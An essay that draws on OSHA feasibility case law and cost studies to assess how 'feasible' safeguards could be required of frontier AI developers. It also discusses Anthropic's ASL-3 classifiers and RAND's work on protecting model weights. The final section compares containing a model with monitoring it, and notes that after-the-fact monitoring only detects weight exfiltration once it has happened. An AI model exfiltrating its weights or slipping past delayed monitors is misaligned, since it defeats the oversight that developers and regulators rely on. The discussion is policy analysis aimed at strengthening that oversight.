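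OSHA lost partly because it had not shown in enough detail that each industry could afford the new limits, although the judges did not find that any industry was unable to. When the regulator bears the burden of proof, a feasibility qualifier can therefore block protection that employers are able to provide.

Assessing feasibility industry by industry can also help workers. The Environmental Law Reporter's digest of the 1988 decision *Building & Constr. Trades Dep't, AFL-CIO v. Brock* describes a union challenge to a later asbestos limit. Brake repair shops employed 93% of the exposed workers in general industry, and these workers' average exposure was already well below the new limit. The D.C. Circuit told OSHA to consider stricter limits for groups of employers that could meet them.

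An AI regulator could study each of the few frontier developers individually, which would make its task easier in one respect. But the companies would hold most of the figures it needed, and they would have little reason to volunteer any that showed they could afford a strict rule.

### Losing ground to a competitor

A developer that can easily afford a safeguard might still object that adopting it would mean falling behind rivals that don't. Suppose that testing on an isolated network delays each new model by a month. If only one company adopts the safeguard, its competitors gain a month on it, and some of its customers may leave. If the law requires every company to adopt it, each still pays for the safeguard and loses a month, but none falls behind the others as a result.

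Under the economic test, a firm's fear of falling behind its competitors is no excuse, because the test applies to an industry where every firm has to comply.

A voluntary policy binds only the developer that adopts it, so that developer may be right to fear being undercut by less careful rivals. Some companies have written conditions about competitors' behavior into their policies for that reason. The fear would be a much weaker objection to a law that also covered those rivals.

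Foreign competition is the strongest objection to this argument. An American rule might not bind a developer abroad whose models American customers can use over the internet, and McGowan did say that the Secretary could consider imports. But he was describing an industry that a rule might leave "unable to compete". AI developers would need evidence of losses on that scale, not just of a foreign rival's progress. Legislators could also reduce the problem by applying the rule to every model offered in the country, wherever its developer is based.

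Frontier developers have another argument because there are so few of them. In its decision on the lead standard, the D.C. Circuit said that an employer facing enforcement could try to prove that "its own demise would wreck the competitive structure of the industry". One of five AI developers might be able to prove that, although one foundry among hundreds could hardly do so. If a security requirement were so expensive that only the two richest developers could meet it, the others could fairly say that the law was creating a duopoly. McGowan suggested addressing that problem by giving companies more time to comply, which would leave the requirement as strict as before.

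### The dispute over stopping at closures

Under the economic test, a regulator may tighten a rule only until it would seriously damage an industry. In *Against Feasibility Analysis*, Masur and Posner (2010) argued that this produces too much regulation in some cases and too little in others, and that the method "should have no place in government regulation". In a Volokh Conspiracy blog post about the article, also titled *Against Feasibility Analysis*, Posner added that neither supporters nor opponents of regulation should want feasibility analysis. The main alternative is cost-benefit analysis, which puts a dollar value on the deaths and illnesses that a rule prevents and compares the total with the cost of compliance.

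David Driesen, a law professor at Syracuse University, replied in 2011 with *Two Cheers for Feasible Regulation*, which imagines a rule that forces television makers to spend $10 million to save one person from a fatal cancer. If they sell a million sets a year, each buyer pays $10 more and hardly notices. Driesen would adopt the rule in that case. If the same $10 million instead closed much of the industry and put 10,000 people out of work, he thinks a rational person could decide either way. A cost-benefit analysis would usually treat the two cases alike because the total cost is the same, and the rule would fail in both because agencies at the time generally valued a life at less than $10 million.

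Masur and Posner's charge of overregulation depends on defining it as regulation that costs more than it is worth. Driesen objects that this definition assumes the superiority of cost-benefit analysis, which is what they set out to prove. He is right about the logic, but the worry about waste remains. If $10 million could save three workers from some other hazard, spending it to save one looks wasteful on almost any view. Driesen can answer that nobody would redirect the money that way, since television buyers who kept their $10 without the regulation might spend it on surgery or recreational drugs.

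The two sides also disagree about how much a lost job matters. Masur and Posner call the cost of job loss transitional at most, and object that feasibility analysis ignores how a rule affects spending on food, transport and children. Driesen cites research showing that people who lose a job remain less happy even after they find another. He argues that a cost spread over millions of consumers does no comparable harm to anyone and should therefore count for nothing. His argument is persuasive for a single rule, but the costs of hundreds of rules might add up to an amount a poor household would notice. Driesen accepts that legislators could usefully review the combined cost of whole programmes.

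Even if jobs deserve special weight, counting plant closures may be a poor way to protect them. Masur and Posner point out that a firm can transfer workers out of a plant it closes, or dismiss workers from one it keeps open. Driesen answers that closures accounted for nearly half of the long-term employees who had lost their jobs in recent years. But that means more than half lost their jobs in some other way, so the figure supports the critics' position almost as much as his.

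Other objections concern how agencies carry out the analysis. An agency can influence the result by how broadly it defines an industry. For the silica rule, OSHA assessed hydraulic fracturing as part of support activities for oil and gas operations, and a narrower category might have been less profitable. The order of rules also affects the result, because an industry that has just paid to comply with one has less money for the next, even if the next would save more lives. Masur and Posner also claim that agencies must choose between existing precautions and an outright ban. The silica rule is a counterexample, since OSHA gave fracturing companies five years partly so that they could adopt controls still under development.

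Driesen concedes that agencies' practice is "less than wholly satisfactory", but maintains that cost-benefit analysis has the same defects and adds more work. An agency must estimate how many people a hazard will harm and then put a price on each illness, and many effects cannot be quantified. Regulators can also apply the results in different ways. They could reject any rule whose costs exceed its benefits, look for the rule with the largest net benefit, or reject a rule only if its costs grossly exceed its benefits, which is close to the British test. Driesen observes that Masur and Posner endorse the first approach and later criticise OSHA for failing to follow the second.

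Both articles deal with ordinary industrial hazards, for which the feasibility test is usually criticised as too strict. It may be too lenient for a possible catastrophe. Suppose a rule would remove a one-in-a-thousand chance that an AI system kills ten million people. On average it would save 10,000 lives, worth $100 billion at $10 million each. If the rule cost $50 billion and bankrupted the industry, cost-benefit analysis would favour it but the feasibility test would forbid it. If the chance were one in a million, the benefit would be only $100 million, and the rule would fail a cost-benefit test badly. An agency would struggle to show which probability is closer to the truth, as it would with the significant-risk test, but it has a much better chance of estimating what an industry can afford.

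Driesen's main reason for stopping at closures is also weaker for AI developers. That reason is the harm to workers who lose their jobs, and a software engineer can probably find a new job more easily than a weaver in a town with one mill. A better reason to spare the industry would be the loss to everyone who uses its products. Driesen mentions this kind of harm but relies on it much less.

### After *Loper Bright*

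Under a 1984 precedent called *Chevron*, U.S. federal courts accepted any reasonable interpretation an agency gave of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges must now decide for themselves what the law means.

The economic test will probably survive, because it never depended on deference to OSHA's reading of the law. *Hodgson*, *Cotton Dust* and the decision on lead exposure are all older than *Chevron*, and the D.C. Circuit wrote in 1980 that courts must "rigorously review" OSHA's interpretation of its powers. The judges deferred to OSHA on facts and predictions, such as the price of ventilation in a foundry. The OSH Act requires courts to review those for substantial evidence, and *Loper Bright* did not change that. The economic part of the silica ruling was almost entirely about evidence of this kind.

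*Loper Bright* may matter more for questions that the courts have not settled. When Justice Scalia described *Cotton Dust* narrowly in *Entergy*, the Court was deferring to the Environmental Protection Agency's interpretation of a different law. If OSHA now claimed that it may weigh costs against benefits when it limits a toxic substance, a court would have to decide whether the Act allows this, and OSHA could not win merely by showing that its interpretation was reasonable.

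The same would be true of a new AI law that used the word "feasible" without defining it. Judges would decide whether foreign competition or a developer's losses count as obstacles, and the agency could not settle either question by regulation. Congress could let the agency decide instead, but it would have to say so in the law.

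## How claims of infeasibility have turned out

A company that tells a regulator it cannot meet a requirement usually knows more about its own plants than the regulator does, but it also has a reason to exaggerate. OSHA issued several of its strictest rules despite such objections, and researchers later studied what compliance had cost and whether plants had closed.

### Vinyl chloride

In 1974 the makers of vinyl chloride and PVC insisted that engineering controls could never bring exposure down to 1 part per million. Hooker Chemical said it could not meet such a limit and keep its plants running, according to *OSHA Vinyl Chloride Standard Quotes*, a collection of industry statements from the Cry Wolf Project, an advocacy group. Goodyear warned that if it had to stop making PVC resin, it would lose 2,000 jobs and its customers would lose many times that number.

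OSHA's own consultant, Snell, largely agreed with the industry. Its report, which Clark (1975) quoted in *Society of the Plastics Industry v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration*, expected PVC makers to run into "engineering uncertainty or infeasibility" below an average of 10 to 15 parts per million. Vinyl chloride then sold for 7.41 cents a pound. Snell forecast that the price would rise to 7.69 cents under a limit of 2 to 5 parts per million, and to 12.71 cents under a limit of about 1. Nearly all of the forecast increase came from tightening the limit to about 1 part per million.

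OSHA answered that no manufacturer had yet installed every available control, so nobody could know how low exposure could go. The judges upheld the limit, and Clark wrote that the companies "simply need more faith in their own technological potentialities". ELR called this a "blithe assurance" and quoted an observer who doubted that the judges' encouragement would make the limit any easier for the industry to meet.

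The industry complied within 18 months, although the rule had allowed seven years. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), a study by a congressional research agency, put the total cost at $228 million to $278 million. OSHA's consultant had forecast about $1 billion. Plants sealed leaks, improved ventilation, redesigned reactors and automated some of the work. Within a year of the rule, one company was also selling a "stripping" process that neither OSHA nor the industry had foreseen, which improved PVC production and lowered exposure. The rise in costs and the industry's loss of capacity were modest.

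The rule accepted respirators wherever engineering controls fell short, so compliance doesn't prove that every job in every plant reached 1 part per million by engineering alone, which the industry had called impossible. But the companies had also wrongly predicted ruin.

### Cotton dust

The textile mills that lost the Cotton Dust case complied too. By the time OSHA published *Occupational Exposure to Cotton Dust* (1985), almost the whole industry had met the limits, at half the cost the agency had predicted in 1978. The American Textile Manufacturers Institute, which had brought the case, now agreed that OSHA should keep the limits.

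Later estimates of the cost were lower still. The Office of Technology Assessment put it at $82.8 million a year, compared with a forecast of $280.3 million. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) cites figures from the economist W. K. Viscusi, who found that mills had spent $269 million on equipment, compared with a forecast of $1.4 billion.

How much of the mills' spending to attribute to the rule is partly a matter of judgement. Foreign competition was pushing them to buy faster machines, which also produced less dust. The rule added little to the spending of a mill that would have bought the machines anyway, but a lot to that of a mill that bought them to comply, though that mill also got higher output. The forecast had assumed that mills would mostly add ventilation and enclosures to their old equipment, and it had also overstated the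 number of workers affected.

Some claims of infeasibility held up. OSHA gave mills two more years to control dust from spinning coarse yarn with a high cotton content, because adding ventilation to the existing machines had run into technical problems. OSHA also rejected the union's 100-microgram limit for yarn, and researchers in the early 1980s found no new technology that would have made that limit widely achievable.

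### Eight OSHA rules, checked years later

Vinyl chloride and cotton dust are famous partly because the predictions failed so badly. The Office of Technology Assessment looked at six other OSHA rules as well, using published studies where good ones existed and commissioning new research for the rest. For five of the eight rules, which dealt with health hazards, it could compare costs:

| Rule and industry studied | Forecast cost | Actual cost |
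|---|---|---|
| Vinyl chloride (1974), producers of vinyl chloride and PVC | About $1 billion in total | $228–278 million |
| Cotton dust (1978), textile mills | $280.3 million a year | $82.8 million a year |
| Lead (1978), smelters that recycle scrap | $150 million in equipment | At most $20 million by early 1994 |
| Ethylene oxide (1984), hospitals | $23.7 million a year | Slightly more than forecast |
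| Formaldehyde (1987), metal foundries | $11.4 million a year | $6.0 million a year |

In six of the eight cases, industry representatives had argued that compliance would be unworkable. Except for the lead smelters, the industries complied without much trouble, and very few companies closed mainly because of the rules. OSHA had judged technological feasibility correctly in seven cases and economic feasibility in six.

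Lead has the largest gap between forecast and actual cost in the table because the smelters didn't install the controls. In 1994 most of them still exceeded the old limit of 200 micrograms, and the new limit was 50. OSHA had counted partly on a new type of furnace, but the only American smelter to use it went bankrupt in the mid-1980s. The price of lead had also collapsed, which left little money for new equipment. Workers did have less lead in their blood by 1994, because of respirators, better hygiene and falling lead levels in the wider environment. Specialists still disagree about whether OSHA misjudged the industry or enforced the rule too leniently. The D.C. Circuit had upheld this part of the rule in 1980 on the basis of expert predictions.

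The other failure was a rule meant to save industry money. In 1988 OSHA allowed factories to use sensors that start a power press automatically once the operator's hands are clear, and expected productivity savings of about $182 million a year. An independent body had to certify each system, but none came forward because insurers and other potential certifiers feared lawsuits and saw too little profit in the work. Six years later, hardly any factory had adopted the technology. A law that made AI developers hire outside auditors could fail in the same way if nobody qualified would accept the liability.

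### Cheap compliance and incomplete compliance

Harrington and colleagues found 25 rules with both an agency cost forecast and a detailed later study. Most were from OSHA and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and the rest were from California and abroad. They called a forecast accurate if the actual cost fell within 25% of the forecast or within the forecast's stated margin of error. Agencies had overestimated the total cost of 12 rules, underestimated it for 2 and been accurate on 5. There wasn't enough evidence to judge the other 6.

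Most of this bias disappears when OSHA's and the EPA's costs are measured per unit of pollution or exposure removed. OSHA overestimated unit costs for three rules, underestimated them for two and was accurate for three. Total costs were often below forecast because the rules removed less pollution than planned. Sometimes there was less to remove, and sometimes companies did not fully comply. For example, OSHA's consultant expected three steel companies to spend about $91 million on the agency's 1976 rule for coke ovens. They spent $5 million to $7 million, largely because they had not done everything the rule required.

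Unless the company installed the safeguard and it worked, a low bill does not show that the safeguard was affordable. The vinyl chloride case meets both conditions reasonably well, but the lead and coke oven cases do not.

### Why forecasts run high

When complying with a rule costs less than forecast, the usual explanation is innovation, which is hard to predict. Once a rule takes effect, companies have a strong reason to look for cheaper ways to comply. Rules that let companies choose their own method or trade permits seem to encourage this most. Costs were below forecast for seven of the eight such rules that Harrington and colleagues examined.

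OSHA sometimes overestimates costs because it prefers proven equipment. It based its cost estimate for the formaldehyde limit on ventilation and enclosures, although suppliers already sold resins that released less of the gas, and most foundries switched to those. The burden of proof that makes it hard for OSHA to set a strict limit can also make the limit look more expensive than it is.

Companies may deliberately exaggerate the cost of complying with a rule, but they can also overestimate it in good faith. They have little reason to pay engineers to find the cheapest way of meeting a rule that may never take effect, so they quote the price of equipment already on sale. Agencies' overestimates also go uncorrected, because companies complain when an estimate is too low but hardly anyone complains when it is too high.

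There is less direct evidence on whether industry exaggerates, because Harrington and colleagues tested agencies' forecasts, not industry's. They cite a 1980 study by the consultants Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett, which found that the EPA tended to overestimate spending on pollution equipment and that industry overestimated it by somewhat more. The gap was larger in California, where the air regulator predicted in 1994 that cleaner-car technology would add $114 to the cost of a vehicle, while an industry estimate was $788. The regulator later found in a survey that the added cost was $83, though it was checking its own forecast.

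Agencies can also underestimate the cost of a ban. In 1988 the EPA estimated that banning aldicarb, an insecticide, would cost $135 million in total. The agency correctly predicted which substitutes farmers would choose but overestimated how well those substitutes would work. A virus spread through potato fields, and the damage to that crop alone may have exceeded $100 million. The EPA later allowed aldicarb again in some places.

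### The claims that nobody tested

These studies have several weaknesses. They are not independent, since six of the 25 rules that Harrington and colleagues examined came from the Office of Technology Assessment's report. The office chose mostly controversial rules and often studied the industries with the hardest problems. It argued that this strengthened its findings, because easier cases would presumably have gone better. Harrington and colleagues worried that their sample was biased in the other direction, because a third of their rules used permit trading or other economic incentives, which are rare in practice and especially likely to cost less than expected.

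Later work has not filled the gap. Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, reviewed studies of 13 major EPA rules. Most of the studies examined how companies had complied, and only some measured parts of the unit cost.

Even an accurate count of past overestimates could mislead. Suppose an agency forecasts a cost of $100 million for each of ten rules. Nine cost $80 million and the tenth costs $280 million. The agency overestimated nine times out of ten, yet its forecasts were right on average. A regulator who lowered every estimate because most had been too high would be badly unprepared for the cost of the tenth rule.

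The most important omission is the rules that agencies never issued. Researchers can usually test a claim of infeasibility only if the regulator rejects it and industry then has to try to comply. When OSHA believes the claim, it drops or weakens the rule. If OSHA is reasonably good at telling true claims from false ones, these studies will include few true ones. But it also accepts some claims that soon stop being true. In 1984 it refused to set a limit of 0.1 parts per million for ethylene oxide, a gas that hospitals use to sterilise equipment, because available instruments could not measure such low levels reliably. Better instruments appeared not long afterwards, but the limit stayed at 1 part per million.

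The record therefore justifies considerable scepticism when an entire industry predicts its own ruin. It gives less reason to doubt a claim about a particular operation, such as spinning coarse yarn, especially if the company has already tried the obvious controls.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

AI developers have a much shorter record. Anthropic's original 2023 policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. The third, ASL-3, was meant mainly to stop people with fairly modest resources and expertise from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. To meet it, the company developed classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. It activated the safeguards in May 2025. Anthropic (2026) wrote the following February that the standard "did prove feasible" and that the company had met it alone, "at reasonable costs".

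This resembles a technology-forcing rule that a company imposed on itself, since Anthropic made the promise first and then improved its classifiers to keep it. After the admission, a rival that called similar safeguards unaffordable might have to explain why Anthropic could afford them. Anthropic says some companies have already adopted comparable classifiers for biological weapons, which makes it harder to dismiss its experience as a special case.

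"Reasonable" is still the company's own description, and its announcement gives no figure for the costs. Classifiers need computing power, and they can annoy customers by blocking harmless questions, such as a biology student's. A smaller developer might find the same costs harder to bear. The coke oven case is a warning here too, because a classifier that misses most dangerous requests could be very cheap. Anyone using ASL-3 as proof of feasibility would need to know both what the safeguards cost and how well they resist determined users.

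Anthropic is much less confident about stronger safeguards, which it says "might prove outright impossible to implement without collective action", and it gave this as one reason for changing its policy. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting model weights from top-priority operations by the most capable attackers. RAND called that level of security "currently not possible" and said it would probably require help from the national security community.

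RAND's support makes Anthropic's claim more credible but doesn't settle it, because OSHA's own consultant supported the PVC makers in 1974. Anthropic's claim is also narrower than the PVC makers' was. Anthropic doubts what one company can do without help, and RAND describes what is possible now. A regulator applying the OSHA test would need to know what a typical developer could achieve by a set deadline, with government help if available.

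## The infeasibility defence of a single employer

Once OSHA has made a rule, disputes about feasibility concern one workplace that an inspector has visited rather than forecasts for a whole industry. The burden of proof then depends partly on the rule's wording. If a rule requires a particular safeguard outright, an employer that did not install it must prove that it could not. If a rule requires only "feasible" safeguards, OSHA may have to prove that feasible ones existed. OSHA's noise rule has the weaker wording, and "feasible" came to require much less under it than in Cotton Dust.

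### Four readings of "feasible" in the noise rule

The noise rule limits workers' exposure to an average of 90 decibels over an eight-hour day, but allows louder noise for shorter periods. Above those levels, employers must use "feasible administrative or engineering controls", such as moving workers between jobs or quietening machines. If these controls do not reduce exposure enough, employers must also provide ear protectors.

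OSHA never had to show that industry could meet this rule. It took the wording from older standards for federal contractors, which Congress had told it to adopt without the usual rulemaking. Nobody had defined "feasible" in those standards either, so the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC), which hears employers' challenges to citations, had to define it. *Sun Ship* (OSHRC, 1982) describes how the Commission's members disagreed.

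In *Continental Can* (1976), a divided Commission held that deciding whether noise controls were economically feasible meant weighing "all relevant cost and benefit factors". The majority reasoned that employers have limited money, so a company forced to spend without limit on noise, which does not kill, might be unable to pay for protection against something that does. Commissioner Cleary dissented, arguing that cost should affect only how quickly an employer had to act. By 1980 another commissioner, Cottine, shared that view, but Cleary now thought that employers need not do anything economically "patently unreasonable". Both rejected *Continental Can* but could not agree on a replacement, so it remained the law.

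Cotton Dust led them to the same answer. The case before them had begun in September 1975, when an inspector followed a blacksmith through a shift at Sun Ship's yard in Chester, Pennsylvania. The blacksmith spent about an hour grinding steel rings for ship hatches at 102 decibels. Over the whole shift, including quieter work, his noise exposure was 1.46 times the limit. OSHA's expert traced the noise to the grinder's air exhaust and to the rings vibrating on a metal workbench. A muffler and a wooden bench with clamps would bring the exposure within the limit for about $2,500. The judge who heard the case dismissed it because OSHA had not estimated indirect costs such as lost productivity.

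Cleary and Cottine set that dismissal aside in December 1982. They read "feasible" as "achievable", as the U.S. Supreme Court had, and stopped comparing costs with benefits. OSHA now had to show either that the controls would not threaten the employer's long-term profitability and competitiveness, or that the employer was unable to pay only because it had fallen behind its industry on safety. Sun Ship had annual sales above $100 million, so it could afford $2,500.

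The *Sun Ship* test was stricter than the one in *Continental Can*, but in one respect it was more favourable to employers than the test for new standards. A court reviewing a new standard will accept that a few weak firms may close. Under *Sun Ship*, a weak firm could defeat a citation if it could not afford to comply, unless its own neglect of safety was the reason. The Commission also let OSHA prove its case one machine at a time, but an employer could answer that fixing every noisy machine in the plant would ruin the firm, even if each repair was cheap.

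Chairman Rowland dissented. He wrote that after four interpretations in six years, "feasible" could mean "whatever an individual adjudicator wants it to mean". He would have refused to enforce the requirement and left OSHA to write a clearer one. A report prepared for the Labor Department had estimated that reducing noise to 90 decibels in every workplace would cost $13.5 billion, and Rowland thought a decision on that scale should be made through rulemaking. He also noted that the blacksmith had been wearing earplugs.

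Rowland had a point about the missing rulemaking. OSHA had gathered evidence about each industry before it cited anyone over lead, whereas for noise the Commission had to work out what employers could afford from the accounts of whichever company had appealed. But his solution would have left many workers with only ear protectors until OSHA finished a new rule, which it had already worked on for about ten years.

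### The return to earplugs

*Sun Ship* lasted only until *Sherwin-Williams* (1984), when the Commission went back to weighing costs against benefits. Several federal appeals courts had accepted that approach, as Rowland had noted in his dissent. One of them, the Ninth Circuit, had done so a month before *Sun Ship* and more than a year after Cotton Dust.

By then OSHA had also changed how it enforced the rule. In 1983 it told inspectors that they should generally accept an effective hearing programme, with ear protectors and regular hearing tests, in place of quieter machines if the programme cost less. The main exception was for noise approaching 100 decibels, where ear protectors might not be enough. Earplugs nearly always cost less than new machinery, so this exception was often the only case in which an employer had to reduce noise. The blacksmith's exposure was equivalent to about 93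 decibels over a full day, so under this policy OSHA would probably not have pursued Sun Ship for failing to install a muffler.

In October 2010 OSHA proposed to go back to reading "feasible" as "capable of being done". Under the proposal, employers would have had to install noise controls unless the cost threatened their ability to stay in business. Business groups objected, and in January 2011 OSHA withdrew the proposal and kept its old enforcement policy. It explained that the problem needed more public outreach and resources than it had expected.

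In 1983 the Commission read the noise rule to require affordable controls whatever their benefit. It did not read the rule that way in 1977 or 1985, although the requirement, including the word "feasible", was the same in all three years. A company's safety policy is at least as exposed to this kind of change, because the company interprets the policy and can also decide not to enforce it.

### What an employer has to prove

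Many OSHA rules require a specific safeguard without mentioning feasibility. An employer cited under one of them can raise the infeasibility defence. The Commission once required employers to show that compliance was impossible, but in *Dun-Par* (1986) it relaxed the test to infeasibility.

To use the defence, an employer must first prove that it could not install the required safeguard, for technical or economic reasons, or that it could not have done the necessary work with the safeguard in place. Extra expense or inconvenience is not enough. The employer must then prove that it protected its workers in some other way, or that no other feasible protection existed.

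Suppose a rule requires guardrails along the open edge of every floor in an unfinished building. A crew has to swing a wall panel into place across one edge, and a rail would block it. The employer could probably show that the rail was infeasible during the lift. It would still lose if it had left the crew without safety harnesses, unless it could prove that harnesses were infeasible too. The defence also would not cover a floor where no panel was going in that day.

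For the second part, the Commission's decision in *Dun-Par* made OSHA prove that a feasible alternative existed. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that ruling in 1988, and the Commission later accepted that the employer must prove both parts. This seems better, because the employer knows its own site and chose how to organise the work. An inspector who arrives after an accident may never see the conditions that supposedly made the safeguard impossible.

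Employers can raise the infeasibility defence only after OSHA has cited them. Relying on it is therefore riskier than applying in advance for a temporary variance, but also less demanding, because employers do not have to warn their workers or submit a plan for eventual compliance.

The duty to use alternative protection would make an AI company's promise much stronger. If a developer promised to test its models on an isolated network "where feasible" and named no substitute, it could argue that it owed nothing once isolation proved infeasible. Under the current *Dun-Par* defence, the developer would have to prove that isolation was infeasible and show what it did instead.

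### Engineering controls before respirators

A duty to use alternatives works only if the alternatives are ranked, because employers will otherwise choose the cheapest. For air contaminants, OSHA puts engineering controls and safer working methods ahead of respirators. *OSHA's Feasibility Policy* explains how these differ. Ventilation or an enclosure keeps a contaminant out of the air without anyone having to do anything. Safer working methods, such as keeping lids on containers or vacuuming dust instead of sweeping it, depend on workers taking care. A respirator leaves the contaminant in the air and protects only the person wearing it.

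OSHA allows respirators mainly in emergencies, during occasional jobs such as cleaning tanks, and where better controls are infeasible, inadequate or not yet installed. Even then, the employer usually has to reduce the contaminant as far as it can before providing respirators.

OSHA's 1992 standard for cadmium, a metal that can cause lung cancer and kidney damage, set the exposure limit at 5 micrograms per cubic metre of air, down from 100 for fumes and 200 for dust. Some industries could not get their air that clean, so OSHA set them a separate limit of 15 or 50 micrograms for the air itself and required respirators to make up the difference. In a plant at 50 micrograms, the respirators had to keep out nine-tenths of the cadmium. OSHA also moved industries into this group if compliance would otherwise have cost them 20% or more of their profits, so an employer could be allowed to provide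 the weaker protection because the stronger one was too expensive.

The *Harvard Law Review* note found the same inconsistency as in the chromium standard, because OSHA relied on respirators to reach 5 micrograms but not to justify a lower limit. The agency said it was reluctant to make many more people wear respirators full time. Yet it estimated that 3 to 15 of every 1,000 workers exposed at the new limit for a working lifetime would still die of lung cancer as a result.

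Ranking the controls was meant to protect workers, and it did stop employers from handing out masks instead of cleaning the air, but it also kept the exposure limit higher than it could have been with masks. OSHA could have required ventilation to bring exposure down to 5 micrograms and masks to reduce it further, to a lower limit.

By contrast, ear protectors became the normal way to comply with the noise rule once cost could be weighed against benefit, even though the rule ranks them below quieter machines. OSHA ranks respirators below ventilation in the same way, and ear protectors have similar weaknesses to respirators.

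### The general duty clause

Where OSHA has no standard for a hazard, it can use the OSH Act's general duty clause, which covers recognised hazards of any kind. The clause does not contain the word "feasible", but the courts have read a feasibility limit into it.

The leading case is *National Realty* (1973), which began after a construction foreman riding on the side of a front-end loader died when it tipped over. The company had a policy against such rides. Judge Wright of the D.C. Circuit, who later wrote the decision on OSHA's lead exposure standard, reasoned that Congress had meant employers to remove only preventable hazards. OSHA therefore had to name the steps the company should have taken and show that they were feasible and likely to help. OSHA lost because it had not shown what more the company should have done to enforce its policy.

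This rule puts the burden of proof on the agency, whereas the infeasibility defence puts it on the employer. The burdens differ because a standard sets out in advance what employers must do, while the general duty clause sets out only the result. If an AI company promised simply to "prevent catastrophic misuse", a court might be equally unwilling to read the promise literally. Anyone who accused the company of a breach might have to identify the safeguard it should have used, which would be difficult for an outsider who had never seen its systems.

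OSHA met this burden in *SeaWorld v. Perez* (2014), a case that arose after a killer whale killed a trainer in Orlando in 2010. OSHA's Federal Register notice *Occupational Safety and Health Standards; Interpretation of the General Duty Clause* (2025) summarises the case. OSHA cited SeaWorld for exposing trainers to close contact with the whales during shows, and the D.C. Circuit agreed that the company had to use barriers or keep a minimum distance. OSHA proved that this was feasible partly by showing that SeaWorld had kept trainers out of the water during shows after the death and that the shows had continued.

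Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, argued in dissent that Congress had known about football, boxing and circuses when it passed the Act, and had never hinted that OSHA could redesign them. He thought the majority's reasoning would allow the agency to forbid punt returns in professional football or speeding in motor racing.

The judges disagreed partly about what SeaWorld's business was. Barriers were feasible if the business was putting on a whale show, but they would abolish it if the business was letting an audience watch people perform in close contact with killer whales. The Act sets no rule for how narrowly to describe an employer's work, and a narrow enough description can make almost any safeguard infeasible.

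### The 2025 proposal to exempt "inherently risky" work

In July 2025 OSHA proposed to adopt Kavanaugh's position. Under the proposed text, the general duty clause would not require an employer to remove a hazard from an inherently risky activity if three conditions were met:

1. The activity is an essential part of a profession or of a performer's job.
2. The employer cannot eliminate the hazard without fundamentally altering or prohibiting the activity.
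3. The employer has made reasonable efforts to control the hazard that do not alter the nature of the activity.

The proposal lists live entertainment, animal performance, extreme sports, motor racing, combat training and dangerous kinds of journalism, but the exemption is "not limited to" these. OSHA estimated that the exemption would affect about 1,500 workers. At an assumed three workers per employer, that came to 514 employers, each of which would save perhaps $1,000 a year.

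Opponents expect a much wider effect. The Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a think tank that studies workers' pay and conditions, misreads OSHA's figures when it says in its comment that OSHA estimated at least 115,000 affected workers. That number counts everyone in the listed entertainment and sports occupations, and OSHA expected the proposal to affect 1% of them. EPI has better grounds to fear that other industries will follow, because the list is open-ended and OSHA asked the public which occupations to add. EPI also warns about hazards that no federal standard covers, such as extreme heat, infectious disease and violence at work. The general duty clause is the main federal protection against these hazards.

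State regulators have objected too. *Interpretation of the General Duty Clause/Limitation for Inherently Risky Professional Activities*, a summary by the law firm Mitchell Williams, reports that Pennsylvania's labour department filed joint comments with attorneys general or labour departments from 16 other states. Bloomberg Government's *OSHA Plan Saps Enforcement Power for Dangerous Jobs, States Warn* (2025) reports that Kentucky had just barred its own agency from going beyond federal requirements, and that a Kentucky official feared OSHA's plan would leave the state's horse-racing and bourbon industries partly unregulated. Jordan Barab, a senior OSHA official under President Obama, called the talk of tackling in football "a red herring" that industry was using as an excuse to weaken the clause.

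Employers' lawyers say the clause can unreasonably burden companies for hazards that are part of the job. JD Supra's *OSHA's Proposed General Duty Clause Modifications* argues that critics misunderstand the proposal's reach and stresses that employers would still have to make "reasonable efforts". Michael Felsen, a retired Labor Department lawyer, doubts that employers need the help. He told Bloomberg Government that cases under the clause are already hard to win (*Safety Agency Eyes New Limits on Catch-All Enforcement Clause*).

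The third condition does preserve part of the duty. A film studio would still have to train its stunt performers and maintain its equipment. But it would only have to make efforts that left "the nature of the activity" unchanged, and the proposal doesn't define that phrase. The Regulatory Review's *Proposed OSHA Rule Is Dangerous for Workers and the Law* objects that the exemption would depend on what the employer determines. The proposed text doesn't give employers that decision, but it also doesn't specify who has to prove that the conditions are met.

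The proposal would also change what feasibility means under the clause. In *SeaWorld*, it was enough that the shows could continue with trainers farther from the whales. Under the proposal, an employer could reply that a show with distant trainers is a different activity. Feasibility would then depend on whether the work could continue in its present form.

OSHA had not made the proposal final by the summer of 2026. Public comment closed in November 2025 (OSHA, *Deregulatory Rulemaking*). The government's July 2026 regulatory agenda, as summarised by the law firm Orr & Reno (2026), still listed it as a proposed rule, with hearings due in August and no date for a final version. Another law firm, Sidley, also expected testimony on it (*OSHA Schedules Public Hearings on Deregulatory Proposals*, 2026). But OSHA's hearing schedule for 19 to 26 August (OSHA, 2026) lists sessions on respirators,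 ladders, chemicals and safety colours, and none on the general duty clause. In December the union UE said in its account of the wider package that OSHA was now free to bring in new rules in 2027, though it discussed only the respirator changes (*Respiratory Protections for Workers Under Threat*, 2026). Employers' existing duties remain until OSHA issues a final rule.

### Monitoring a model instead of containing it

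AI developers face a similar choice between a stronger safeguard and a cheaper substitute. They can contain a model by limiting what it can reach, for example by testing it on a network with no internet connection. Or they can monitor it, letting it reach more while software or staff watch for dangerous actions. Containment, like ventilation, works whether or not anyone notices a problem. Monitoring is more like an earplug, because it leaves the hazard in place and has to work every time.

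The comparison has limits because monitors differ. A monitor that checks each action and blocks dangerous ones before they run is itself a form of containment, whereas one that reviews records the next morning can only report that the model's weights were exfiltrated overnight. A policy that promises "monitoring" as a substitute would need to specify which kind.

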